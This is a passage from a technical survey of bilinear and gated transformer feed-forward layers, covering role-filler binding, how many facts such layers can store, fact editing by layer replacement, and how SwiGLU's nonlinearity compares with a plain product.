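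The last row of the table covers a variant of MAP that rounds every bundle back to +1s and −1s. The bound assumes that roles and fillers come from separate sets, that each role occurs only once, and that all the pairs are added before a single rounding. If the system rounds after every addition, the first item agrees with the result in a fraction 1/2 + 1/2ʳ of the coordinates after r items, which is 50.1% after ten. Transformers don't have this problem, because the residual stream adds its inputs without rounding.

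### When the entries are not +1 and −1

The entries of a trained role factor Wr will rarely be +1 or −1, so unbinding by multiplication is inexact. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* notes that this also happens in a system that starts from sign vectors, once a vector is a sum of others.

The size of the loss follows from a short derivation. Suppose that all entries of the roles and fillers are independent, with mean 0 and mean square 1, and let κ be the mean of r⁴. Estimate f₁ by multiplying the bundle by r₁ and then by a constant α:

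f̂ = α(r₁² f₁ + crosstalk).

The crosstalk has mean square L − 1 in each coordinate, so the mean squared error is

1 − 2α + α²(κ + L − 1).

The best α is 1/(κ + L − 1), which leaves an error of 1 − 1/(κ + L − 1). Estimating zero for every coordinate would give an error of 1.

For entries of +1 and −1, κ = 1 and the error is (L − 1)/L, which is zero for a single pair. For Gaussian entries, κ = 3 and the error is (L + 1)/(L + 2), so even a single pair has an error of 2/3. A single pair has no crosstalk, so this error comes entirely from the uneven scaling of the filler's coordinates, which no single α can correct. Entries drawn uniformly from an interval centered on zero, as in Gayler's original proposal, have κ = 1.8 and a single-pair error of 4/9.

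Hiratani and Sompolinsky asked which binding operation of the quadratic form described earlier minimises this error for Gaussian vectors. They started from random binding and unbinding tensors for vectors of length 48 and improved them step by step. All ten runs with a single pair converged to an error of 1/5, compared with 1/2 for circular convolution. After a change of coordinates, the optimised tensors consisted of eight-by-eight blocks whose pattern matched the multiplication rule of the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers.

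By the earlier derivation, binding in blocks reduces the error. Octonion binding cuts both vectors into blocks of eight and multiplies matching blocks. Unbinding returns each filler block multiplied by the squared length of its matching role block. A sum of eight squares varies much less, relative to its mean, than a single square, so one constant α corrects all the blocks fairly well. For blocks of size b, the error with one pair is 2/(b + 2), which is 2/3 for the Hadamard product (b = 1), 1/2 for complex numbers (b = 2), 1/3 for quaternions (b = 4) and 1/5 for octonions (b = 8). The improvement stops at eight because no larger system of this kind has a product that preserves length.

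| Binding | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hadamard product, entries +1 and −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Hadamard product, Gaussian entries | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Circular convolution, Gaussian entries | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Octonion binding, Gaussian entries | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

By 16 pairs the four errors agree to two decimal places, because crosstalk from the other pairs outweighs everything else. Hiratani and Sompolinsky prove a more general result. If unbinding returns the filler at its correct average size and the bundle has the same length as its members, then for large L the error of any quadratic binding is at least about L, apart from a constant and under a mild technical condition. A random binding tensor and the Hadamard product both come close to that limit, and the Hadamard product has an error of L + 1. When many pairs share a vector, a trained layer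 would therefore gain almost no capacity from a specially structured product.

Clean-up can still work with an error of 0.94. The error measures how exactly the filler comes back, but clean-up only has to tell the filler apart from other known vectors. With Gaussian entries, the sensitivity becomes √(N/(L + 2)). For 64 pairs in 4,096 dimensions that is 7.9 instead of 8, although the right filler's score also varies slightly more. Hiratani and Sompolinsky tested retrieval from a dictionary of 5,000 items with vectors of only 96 entries. Errors stayed far below chance even with a dozen pairs. Octonion binding had an advantage for small L, but it disappeared by L = 20 when they lengthened the vectors in proportion.

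### Why division amplifies noise

Dividing by the role instead of multiplying removes the uneven scaling. With several pairs, however, the division also applies to the crosstalk:

c/r₁ = f₁ + (r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + r_L ⊙ f_L)/r₁.

Dividing by r₁ turns crosstalk of size 1 into crosstalk of size 10 in a coordinate where r₁ is 0.1. For Gaussian roles, the mean square of 1/r₁ is infinite, so a few coordinates can outweigh all the others. Multiplying by r₁ instead shrinks the coordinates where r₁ is small and the filler therefore contributed little.

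The best linear estimate for each coordinate is c multiplied by r₁/(r₁² + L − 1). This is division by r₁ when there is one pair, and close to multiplication by a small constant times r₁ when there are many. A bilinear layer that receives the bundle and the role can do the multiplication but not the division, so it is better suited to full bundles than to single pairs.

The Walsh-Hadamard architecture of Alam and colleagues does divide, but it avoids the problem by using vectors with hardly any entries close to zero. Each entry is drawn with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, with means −μ and +μ and variance 1/N, so the entries still average zero. With μ = 1 and N = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, and nearly all entries have an absolute value between 0.95 and 1.05. These are almost the sign vectors of MAP, for which division and multiplication are the same operation.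 In both systems, the cosine similarity between the recovered filler and the true one falls as 1/√L, where L is the number of pairs in the bundle. Alam and colleagues multiply it by √L, so that a filler that is present scores about 1 regardless of L.

Training imposes no such rule on a gated layer, so some entries of Wr may be close to zero, which would nearly erase the filler coordinates they multiply.

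### Similar roles and similar fillers

So far all the vectors have been random and therefore nearly orthogonal, but in a language model related words tend to have similar vectors. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* lists as one required property of binding that similar roles bound to similar fillers should give similar results. For random projections, we can calculate exactly how similar the results are.

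Suppose that W reads only the role and V only the filler, and that their rows are independent random vectors with Gaussian entries of variance 1. Let r and r′ be two roles and f and f′ two fillers, all of length 1. A hidden unit with rows w and v contributes (w·r)(v·f)(w·r′)(v·f′) to the dot product of the two bound pairs. Because w and v are independent, the average splits into two factors, r·r′ and f·f′. Over m hidden units,

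(Wr ⊙ Vf)·(Wr′ ⊙ Vf′) ≈ m (r·r′)(f·f′).

The overlap of two bound pairs is the product of the role overlap and the filler overlap. If two roles have a cosine of 0.5 and two fillers a cosine of 0.8, the bound pairs have a cosine of about 0.40, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 for m = 4,096.

Mild similarities therefore do little harm, since overlaps of 0.1 in both role and filler leave an overlap of only 0.01 between the pairs. Large similarities between roles can make a wrong filler score as high as the correct one. Suppose a bundle contains agent-dog and patient-man, and the two roles have a cosine of 0.5. A query with "agent" gives "dog" a score of 1 and "man" a score of 0.5, in units of m. If "man" also fills a third role that has a cosine of 0.5 with "agent", its score rises to 1 and it ties with "dog". Longer vectors reduce random crosstalk relative to the signal, but they would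 not break this tie, because the crosstalk here is systematic and grows at the same rate as the signal.

How well a layer keeps fillers apart depends on the overlap between Wr and Wr′. A trained layer can therefore do better than random projections if W maps similar roles to nearly orthogonal vectors, or worse if W maps distinct roles to similar vectors.

### Back to the residual stream

Other layers can read the bound pairs only after D maps the m hidden units back to d dimensions. With Shazeer's widths of m = 2,048 and d = 768, 16 random pairs would have a sensitivity of √(2,048/16) = 11.3 in the hidden layer. After the down-projection, the sensitivity is at most √(768/16) = 6.9, which requires the rows of D to be orthogonal and of equal length. With independent random entries in D, it is about 5.9. At 6.9, a search among 50,000 candidates fails about once in 200 attempts, whereas at 11.3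 it practically never fails.

Hiratani and Sompolinsky's lower bound leads to the same conclusion. For fillers of length n in a bundle of length N, the error is at least about nL/N when L is large. This bound doesn't depend on the hidden width. If the roles and fillers each occupy 384 dimensions and D writes the bundle into 768, the error is at least about L/2, whether the layer has 1,000 hidden units or 100,000. Extra hidden units can make the binding more accurate, but they don't enlarge the space that holds the bound pairs.

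This space is probably sufficient for structures the size of a sentence. Hiratani and Sompolinsky cite psychological estimates that people hold fewer than ten items in short-term memory, and ten random pairs in 768 dimensions still have a sensitivity of 8.8. But the pairs share the residual stream with the token's embedding and the outputs of other layers. Any of these vectors, even one unrelated to binding, adds crosstalk if it overlaps with the directions that a later layer uses for unbinding.

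Training could reduce the competition by adjusting D so that pairs that often occur together map to orthogonal directions. But at most d pairs can be mutually orthogonal, and giving each familiar combination its own direction turns the layer into the bank of detectors described earlier, which has no direction reserved for a new word.

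## How many facts can a bilinear layer store in its weights?

The number of facts a bilinear layer can store grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters. Bound pairs share one activation vector, so retrieving them depends on √(N/L). Facts in the weights do not share a vector, because at each token position the layer receives one key and returns only its value. A layer of Shazeer's size (d = 768, m = 2,048) has 4.7 million weights but outputs only 768 numbers at a time.

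A fact here consists of a key vector kᵢ, which might represent "the capital of France", and a value vector vᵢ, which would then represent "Paris". A layer stores a set of F facts if its output for every key has a larger dot product with that key's value than with any other value. Clean-up in a VSA uses the same criterion, and so does a language model when it picks its most likely next token.

A counting argument gives the minimum size. Suppose the layer has P parameters of b bits each, and each of the F keys can have any of M values. The parameters have 2^(bP) possible settings and there are M^F possible fact sets, so the layer can store any fact set we choose only if bP ≥ F log₂ M. Storing 65,536 facts, each with 65,536 possible values, therefore takes at least 16 bits per fact, or about a million bits in total. If b is constant, P has to grow at least as fast as F log M.

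### From a sum of outer products to a gated layer

The simplest memory of this kind is a Hebbian memory, a single matrix that sums the outer products of values and keys, T = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ. Multiplying T by a key k returns the sum of all the values, each weighted by its own key's overlap with k, kᵢ·k. Orthogonal keys prevent interference between values, as orthogonal roles do in Smolensky's tensor product, but d dimensions allow at most d orthogonal keys.

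Random keys do much better. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that they let a d-by-d matrix store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, because the right value only has to outscore the others, not be recovered exactly. The paper also constructs an MLP whose capacity is nearly proportional to md. This MLP raises the overlap kᵢ·k to a power, so that unrelated keys interfere less. The guarantee is still far from the counting bound, since the number of parameters it requires grows as F log¹² F instead of F log F.

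Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, closed this gap with a gated layer for values that are well separated. They use random projection to shorten each value to a code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. They also choose a random gate matrix. With the gate fixed, the layer's output is linear in the up projection, so they can solve a system of linear equations for weights that return the exact code for every key. A random matrix then expands the code back to full width. In their experiments, this construction used 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani's, although layers trained by gradient descent were about 20 times smaller still. The main proof assumes a gate function that is smooth and not a polynomial, such as Swish, so it does not cover the bilinear layer.

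### A bilinear layer with random projections

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler construction that is exactly a bilinear layer. It has three steps.

1. Fill W and V with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1.
2. For each key, compute the product vector p(k) = (Wk) ⊙ (Vk)/√m. (The factor 1/√m only sets the scale and can be moved into W and V.)
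3. Set D to the sum of each value times its key's product vector, D = v₁p(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_F p(k_F)ᵀ.

This is the Hebbian memory again, with p(k) in place of k. For a query z, the layer returns

D p(z) = Σᵢ vᵢ K(kᵢ, z), where K(k, z) = p(k)·p(z).

The kernel K measures how strongly a query activates each stored fact. With random projections, the overlap between two bound pairs is, on average, the overlap of their roles times the overlap of their fillers. Here the key is both role and filler, so K(k, z) is (k·z)² on average.

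With a finite number of hidden units, K only approximates the square. For keys of length 1, K between a key and itself has mean 1 and standard deviation √(8/m), and K between two orthogonal keys has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. At m = 2,048, these standard deviations are about 0.06 and 0.02.

### The decoding margin

The decoding margin of fact i against a wrong value vⱼ is the difference between their scores. It splits into two parts:

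margin = (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ K(kᵢ, kᵢ) + Σ over t ≠ i of (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ).

The first part is the signal, which is close to 1 for random values of length 1. The sum is the crosstalk from all the other facts. Each of its terms is the product of a value overlap of about 1/√d and a kernel error of about 1/√m, with a random sign. The crosstalk in any one score therefore has a standard deviation of about √(F/(md)). With 10,000 facts in a layer of Shazeer's size, this is 0.08, which is small compared with the signal. But each of the 10,000 keys must score its correct value above 9,999 wrong ones, so even the largest crosstalk in about 100 million comparisons must be too small to change the result.

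The worst case adds a factor of √(log F). For random unit-length keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that with high probability

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F/(md)),

where C is a constant that they do not specify. The bound is positive when md exceeds C²F log F, so the number of parameters needed grows as F log F, the rate in the counting argument. It matches that rate in the number of parameters, but not quite in bits, because the proof needs a precision that grows with log d. They also show that no other kernel with m features can reduce the crosstalk by more than logarithmic factors if it is chosen independently of the values.

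The theorem requires the number of hidden units, m, to stay below roughly d². Beyond that, adding hidden units stops helping, because d coordinates have only d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairwise products, including squares. For d = 768 there are about 295,000 such products, so ordinary layers are far below the limit.

We can roughly estimate the constant from the extreme scores. The lowest of F correct scores falls about √(2 ln F) standard deviations below its average, and the highest of its rivals rises by about as much. The margin between them vanishes when 2√(2 ln F) × √(F/(md)) = 1, which means F ln F = md/8. For a layer of Shazeer's size, this gives about 20,000 facts, and random variation in the signal would lower the figure further. At 14.3 bits per fact, the layer would hold about 0.06 bits per parameter. Trained transformers store far more per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026),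 in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier measurements of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic biographies and 3.6 for random sequences.

### How well the law holds

Garcia and colleagues tested the margin law on random keys and values, varying the number of facts and the hidden width separately. The predicted curve explained at least 97% of the variance in the smallest margin.

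To measure capacity, they fixed d at 64, 90 or 128 and searched for the smallest hidden width that stored every fact in sets of up to d² facts. They compared three versions of their own construction with Nichani's and with layers trained by gradient descent. The plain version is the random one described above. The whitened version also corrects D for correlations between the hidden units. The data-dependent version, which gives the large savings, replaces the random V and then the random W with least-squares solutions for the particular facts, and whitens the result.

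| At an equal number of facts | Layer alone | Inside a transformer block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nichani's construction, relative to the data-dependent one | 10–104 times more parameters | 15–63 times more |
| Data-dependent construction, relative to a trained layer | 6–10 times more parameters | at most 3 times more |

The figures for the transformer block come from a recall task. The input is a string of junk tokens containing one key, followed by a query token, and the block must output the key's value. Attention has to find the key and pass it to the fact-storing layer. Because attention could also memorise the answers, Garcia and colleagues trained it with one frozen fact-storing layer, swapped in another that stored different facts, and counted only correct answers about the new facts. For this to work, they had to remove the residual connection after attention and fix two of the attention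 matrices to the identity. When they measured accuracy on the original facts instead, which is a looser criterion, blocks with the same number of parameters stored two to eight times as many facts. Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to attention storing some of the facts.

### Noisy keys and clustered embeddings

Attention never delivers a key exactly, because some of the junk leaks in, and the error grows with the length of the junk string. A layer that stores every fact by only a tiny margin will then return wrong values. Garcia and colleagues showed this with 2,048 facts at d = 128, by inserting trained layers of 16 different widths behind a frozen attention layer. As the width increased, the layers on their own reached perfect storage as soon as the smallest margin became positive, but the whole block reached it only when that margin was well above zero.

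An error in the key changes the output by at most the size of the error times the layer's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply its output can vary. The answer stays correct if the margin is larger than the resulting change in the scores. Dugan and colleagues had already found that transforming the embeddings to spread them out more evenly let a layer store more facts, but raised its Lipschitz constant and made the facts harder for a transformer to use.

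Real embeddings are also clustered, which weakens the guarantee. For arbitrary keys and values, Garcia and colleagues replace the constant in the margin bound with four measured quantities:

- key crowding: how strongly a query activates the wrong facts;
- value crowding: how much the values overlap;
- alignment: whether the facts that a query wrongly activates are also the ones whose values are easiest to confuse;
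- signal strength: how large the correct score is.

The required number of parameters grows with the square of a ratio, which is the product of the first three quantities divided by the fourth. If clustering doubles the key crowding and changes nothing else, the layer needs four times as many parameters. In tests on random embeddings stretched along one direction to make them cluster, the bound still explained at least 95% of the variance in the margin.

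Another test used the inputs and outputs of Qwen3-0.6B's middle MLP layer on Wikipedia text as keys and values. The whitened construction stored between 512 and 16,384 of these pairs with 98% recall, and its size grew as F log F. This shows that the construction can handle the geometry of a language model, but not how Qwen's own layer produces those outputs.

### Editing facts by replacing the layer

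If all the facts are in one layer, replacing that layer should edit them. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell", covering 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with the facts stored in a frozen bilinear layer. They then assigned new authors to 10% of the books, trained a replacement layer on the full revised list, and swapped it in without changing the rest of the transformer.

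The score, from 0 to 1, combines accuracy on the edited facts, on rephrasings of them, and on facts that should have stayed the same. Replacement scored 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best of three methods that adjust the existing weights, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the other words rose by only 2%. With a constructed layer in place of the trained one, replacement still scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best alternative.

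The comparison favours replacement in one respect, since it starts from a complete list of the facts in the layer, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. The experiment matters for the question of binding because it confirms that the transformer reads its answers from this layer.

### What the product contributes

In this memory, D joins a key to its value through the outer product of v and p(k). This is Smolensky's tensor product, with the result stored in weights instead of activations. The elementwise product multiplies the key with itself, which makes different keys less alike. It does not join the key to its value, which is not part of the layer's input.

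This matters most when keys are made of parts that other keys share. In Nichani's analysis of factual recall, attention outputs the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, s + r, and the MLP has to map it to the answer. Suppose all subject and relation vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. A query then has a dot product of 2 with its own key, 1 with a key that shares only the subject or only the relation, and 0 with the rest. The ratio of a full match to a half match is therefore 2 to 1 under the linear kernel and 4 to 1 under the quadratic one.

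The difference can determine the answer. Suppose Alice's native language is French and her second language is English, while Bob's are the reverse. The query is Alice + native.

| Stored key | Answer | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice + native | French | 2 | 4 |
| Alice + second | English | 1 | 1 |
| Bob + native | English | 1 | 1 |
| Bob + second | French | 0 | 0 |

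With the linear kernel, French and English both score 2. No other matrix could do better on all four queries, because a linear map must give the same total output for any two pairs of queries with the same sum. Alice + native and Bob + second have the same sum as Alice + second and Bob + native, but the correct answer is French for both queries in the first pair and English for both in the second. With the quadratic kernel, French scores 4 and English scores 2.

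Expanding the square shows where the advantage comes from. If a is the overlap of the two subjects and b the overlap of the two relations, then

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The term 2ab is the similarity of two bound pairs. It is nonzero only if both parts match, and it supplies half of the full match's score of 4. The terms a² and b² come from multiplying the subject by itself and the relation by itself, and half matches score above zero only because of them. The random construction therefore increases the advantage of full matches but doesn't separate the subject from the relation. If W acted only on relations and V only on subjects, the kernel would be ab, and French would score 1 and English 0.

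An MLP can also store such facts without random features. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one that takes sums of the same kind and reserves three hidden units for every possible pair of a subject and an answer. It would need three million units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, whereas the random memory spreads every fact over all its units.

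If the relation is the role and the subject is the filler, the random memory meets none of the four tests for binding. Each projection responds to both parts, so neither is read separately. The output is the answer, so it doesn't show which subject was in the input when two subjects share an answer. The memory also can't reuse a relation with a new subject. "Carol + native" half-matches every stored fact about native languages, so French and English tie. Nichani and colleagues observed a similar stage in training, when their model gave plausible answers based on the relation alone. Finally, no later component uses the relation to recover the subject.

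The layer fits role-filler binding only slightly better if we treat the whole key as the role and the value as the filler. The output then preserves the filler's identity, and replacing the layer confirms that the transformer uses this information. But both projections still take the key as input, a new value requires changing D, and nothing uses the key again to unbind the output.

### What training finds

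A construction shows what the weights of a bilinear layer can do, but training may not produce such weights. *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that any MLP equals a Hebbian memory of its own outputs on a set of examples, once the kernel is corrected for correlations between hidden units. The only condition is that the examples vary enough for the correction to exist. The proof multiplies D by the correlation matrix and then by its inverse, which returns D. This works for any D, however it was produced, so despite the paper's title, the theorem is not evidence that training adds up facts one by one.

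In the simpler case of a single matrix, a trained matrix can store more facts than the Hebbian sum. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many facts F a d-by-d matrix can hold as d becomes large. The Hebbian sum fails when F ln F reaches d²/8, while the best possible matrix works until d²/2, and matrices trained by gradient descent behave like the best one. In the Hebbian sum, the correct answers' scores are high on average but vary widely, so some fall below the scores of wrong answers. The optimal matrix raises nearly all of them to just above the highest score that a wrong answer is likely to reach. Bilinear layers may well follow the same pattern, since trained ones need 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best construction.

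Language models also train their embeddings, which all these constructions hold fixed. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, including the embeddings, on random triples of subject, relation and object, and searched for the smallest width at which the model memorised every triple. From 45 to 49,920 facts, that width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of attention and MLP weights therefore grew as the square of that logarithm, far more slowly than F log F. The counting bound still holds, because the embedding table grew with the number of facts and could store much of the information. In a trained model, the keys can adapt to the facts, and the weights of a gated layer may store only part of the information about them.

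## What does the nonlinearity in SwiGLU and GEGLU change?

The nonlinearity in SwiGLU and GEGLU halves the bilinear product and adds a term that does not depend on the sign of the gate value. When the gate value is strongly positive, the two terms add up to the full product, and when it is strongly negative, they cancel. Language models train almost as well without the extra term, so most of the advantage of gated layers over ungated ones comes from the multiplication.

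### Half a product and a sign-blind term

Swish, GELU and ReLU all have the form z·s(z), where s rises from 0 to 1 and s(−z) = 1 − s(z). For Swish, s is the sigmoid σ. Since

tanh(z/2) = (1 − e⁻ᶻ)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 2σ(z) − 1,

the sigmoid equals ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). Multiplying by z gives an exact split:

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2).

For GELU, s is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which equals ½ + ½ erf(z/√2). The error function erf is another S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. For ReLU, s jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The matching splits are

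GELU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) erf(z/√2) and ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

In each case the second term is the same for z and −z. For Swish, for example, z and tanh(z/2) change sign together, so their product does not change. A SwiGLU unit with gate value g and up value u therefore computes

Swish(g) u = gu/2 + (g/2) tanh(g/2) u,

which is half a bilinear unit plus a term that depends only on the size of g and on u.

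*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) uses this split to recover a layer's weights from its outputs. In a layer with no bias terms, negating the input x also negates g and u, so gu stays the same and the other term changes sign. The average of the layer's outputs at x and −x is therefore exactly half the output of the bilinear layer with the same three matrices. For example, a SwiGLU unit with a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3 gives −5.28. At −x, the values are −2 and 3, and the unit gives −0.72. The average is −3, half the bilinear unit's −6.

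The split also shows that a SwiGLU layer can do anything a bilinear layer can, given twice as many hidden units. Because Swish(g) − Swish(−g) = g, subtracting one SwiGLU unit from another with the opposite gate and the same up value reproduces one bilinear unit exactly. A SwiGLU layer with 2,048 hidden units can therefore bind or store whatever a bilinear layer with 1,024 can. A single SwiGLU unit can also approximate a bilinear unit. For example, if we divide its gate row by 100 and multiply its column of D by 200, a gate value of 3 acts as 3.045.

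A bilinear layer cannot exactly reproduce a SwiGLU layer, because its outputs are sums of products of two input coordinates and Swish is not a polynomial. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the three-way table of numbers that fully describes a bilinear layer has no counterpart for a layer with an activation function.

### When the unit multiplies and when it shuts

The table shows the factor by which a unit multiplies its up value at three gate values. The second and third columns are the two parts of Swish.

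| Gate value z | z/2 | Sign-blind term | Swish(z) | GELU(z) | ReLU(z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6 | −3 | 2.985 | −0.015 | −0.000 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.985 | 5.985 | 6.000 | 6 |

At a gate input of 6, the unit multiplies almost exactly as a bilinear unit would. At −6, the up value has almost no effect on the output. At 0.2, the sign-blind term is small and the unit computes roughly half the product. The same holds at −0.2, where the factor is −0.090. *ParGLU* (2026), a paper on mixing gated and ungated units, notes that the leading term of SwiGLU near zero is the product of its two projections.

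For Swish, the sign-blind term is tanh(|z|/2) times as large as the bilinear one. This ratio is 10% at |z| = 0.2, 46% at 1, 76% at 2 and 96% at 4, so a trained SwiGLU layer is closer to bilinear when its gate values are closer to zero. For ReLU, the two terms are always the same size, so the unit is either fully open or fully shut, with no gradual region in between.

The Swish gate can still reverse the sign of the up value, but only weakly, because its lowest value is about −0.28, at z = −1.28. The corresponding factor in a bilinear unit can be any negative number.

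Swish with an adjustable β, zσ(βz), equals z/2 + (z/2) tanh(βz/2). At β = 0 only z/2 remains, so the gated layer computes half the bilinear product. *Ghost in the Kernel* notes that the function behaves like ReLU when β is very large. Increasing β from zero therefore takes the layer from bilinear, up to a constant factor, through SwiGLU and towards ReGLU, the gated layer that uses ReLU.

### Which properties of binding survive

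Suppose the gate projection W reads only the role r and the up projection V reads only the filler f. The layer then computes D(Swish(Wr) ⊙ Vf), which is still linear in the filler. For a fixed role, the layer applies the matrix D diag(Swish(Wr)) V to the filler, which is the bilinear layer's matrix with Swish(Wr) in place of Wr. One role can therefore still work with many fillers, and similar fillers still give similar outputs.

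A SwiGLU layer can also query a whole bundle at once, if the gate reads the role used as the query and the up projection reads the bundle. For two bound pairs c₁ and c₂,

Swish(Wr) ⊙ V(c₁ + c₂) = Swish(Wr) ⊙ Vc₁ + Swish(Wr) ⊙ Vc₂.

If the bundle is in the gate, the gate's output is no longer the sum of its outputs for the separate items. Suppose two items contribute 3 and −3 to the same gate value. Together they give Swish(0) = 0, but separately they give 2.86 and −0.14, which add up to 2.72. The layer therefore can't be expanded into separate products for each pair of inputs, as a bilinear layer can, and anything that leaks into the gate can change how strongly a unit passes on its filler.

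Because only one factor passes through the nonlinearity, it also matters which factor carries the filler. In SwiGLU, a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3 give −5.28, but swapping them gives −0.28. If the signs of a filler's coordinates carry information, the filler is better placed in the up projection, because the gate would suppress most of its negative coordinates.

Binding is its own inverse in multiply-add-permute (MAP), but the nonlinearity also removes this property. If Swish acts on the role during both binding and unbinding, the filler coordinate comes back with the right sign but multiplied by 0.53 for a role entry of +1 and by 0.07 for a role entry of −1. For role entries of +a and −a, the ratio between these multipliers is e²ᵃ, which is about 1.5 for a = 0.2 and about 160,000 for a = 6. At a = 6, the filler coordinates with negative role entries are effectively lost.

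Losing the negative entries makes different roles more alike. Two roles with independent random entries of +a and −a have a cosine of about zero. After both pass through Swish, their average cosine is t²/(1 + t²), where t = tanh(a/2). This is 0.01 for a = 0.2, 0.18 for a = 1, and 0.50 for a = 6. A cosine of 0.50 is enough for the ties described earlier, in which a wrong filler scores as high as the correct one.

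A later component could avoid these ties by unbinding with the original signed role instead of its gated copy, but capacity would be lower. Because the gate shuts off half the coordinates, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from √(N/L) to √(N/(2L)), so a vector of length N holds half as many pairs at the same ratio. For 16 pairs in 2,048 hidden units, the ratio is 8 instead of 11.3. Pairs of units with opposite gates would avoid both problems but need twice the width. SwiGLU can therefore support binding, but less efficiently than a bilinear layer unless the gate values stay small or the roles have mostly positive entries.

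### What removing the nonlinearity costs

If shutting off units were the main benefit of gating, bilinear layers should perform much worse than SwiGLU. The earliest evidence is mixed. In the convolutional network of Dauphin and colleagues, replacing linear layers with bilinear ones nearly halved perplexity, to 61, but adding the sigmoid gate lowered it by about 20 more points.

In transformers, a sigmoid gate does worse than a gate with no nonlinearity. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) repeated Shazeer's comparison as part of a larger test of changes to the transformer. The table gives the log-perplexity on held-out text after pre-training for both sets of experiments. Absolute values are not comparable between the two sets because the training setups differed.

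| Layer | Shazeer's experiments (2020) | Repetition (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, ungated | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU, ungated | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish, ungated | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 1.814 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU or Swish in an ungated layer does not help, but replacing it with a plain product achieves 71% of SwiGLU's improvement in the first column and 82% in the second. Bilinear layers and ReGLU differ by at most 0.005, and which one does better depends on the column, so shutting units off abruptly has no clear benefit. The smoother gates of GEGLU and SwiGLU have a small but consistent advantage.

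The repetition was not fully independent, since Shazeer co-authored it and both sets of experiments built on Google's T5 model, but it also covered more tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the average score was 71.7 with ReLU, 75.3 with bilinear layers and 76.0 with SwiGLU. On English-to-German translation, the bilinear model scored 26.5, about the same as ReLU's 26.6, while the other gated models scored between 26.9 and 27.1.

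Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After equal amounts of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. But bilinear layers ran faster, and after equal training time the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.337 with ReGLU and 1.336 with SwiGLU. Faster software for the gated layers could change this result.

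In a January 2026 experiment that reached about 500 million parameters, an interpretability researcher trained four language models on web text, pairing SwiGLU or bilinear layers with standard or bilinear attention. Bilinear attention multiplies two attention patterns and omits the softmax. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, because of its attention. The researcher estimated that bilinear attention was between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. The bilinear variants had done much worse in smaller models, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for standard attention at that size.

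*Training nGPT* (2026) reports larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, but compares SwiGLU only with squared ReLU and not with a bilinear layer. The gap between SwiGLU and squared ReLU grew with scale, so SwiGLU's small advantage over bilinear layers may grow too.

Other recent work changes the gate without removing it. For large positive gate values, a SwiGLU unit grows with the square of its input, and *PowLU* (2026) identifies this growth as a risk to stable training. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests a gate that closes for large positive values as well as large negative ones. With 9 million parameters, this gate gave a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU in all three paired runs (5.720 against 5.727 on average), and with 30 million the training curves were nearly identical. Small models, at least, seem to train about as well without the region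 where SwiGLU is closest to the full product.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removes the nonlinearity from the neurons. Each layer has many neurons and selects a tiny fraction of them for each input. At equal computation, the models had lower perplexity with linear neurons. This does not test the bilinear layer, because the selection step is nonlinear and still turns off most neurons. The result suggests that turning off units can be useful but does not require a function like Swish.

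### Converting a trained model

Lowering β in the adjustable Swish to 0 turns an existing SwiGLU model into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained the bilinear model on 280 million more. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data without changing β.

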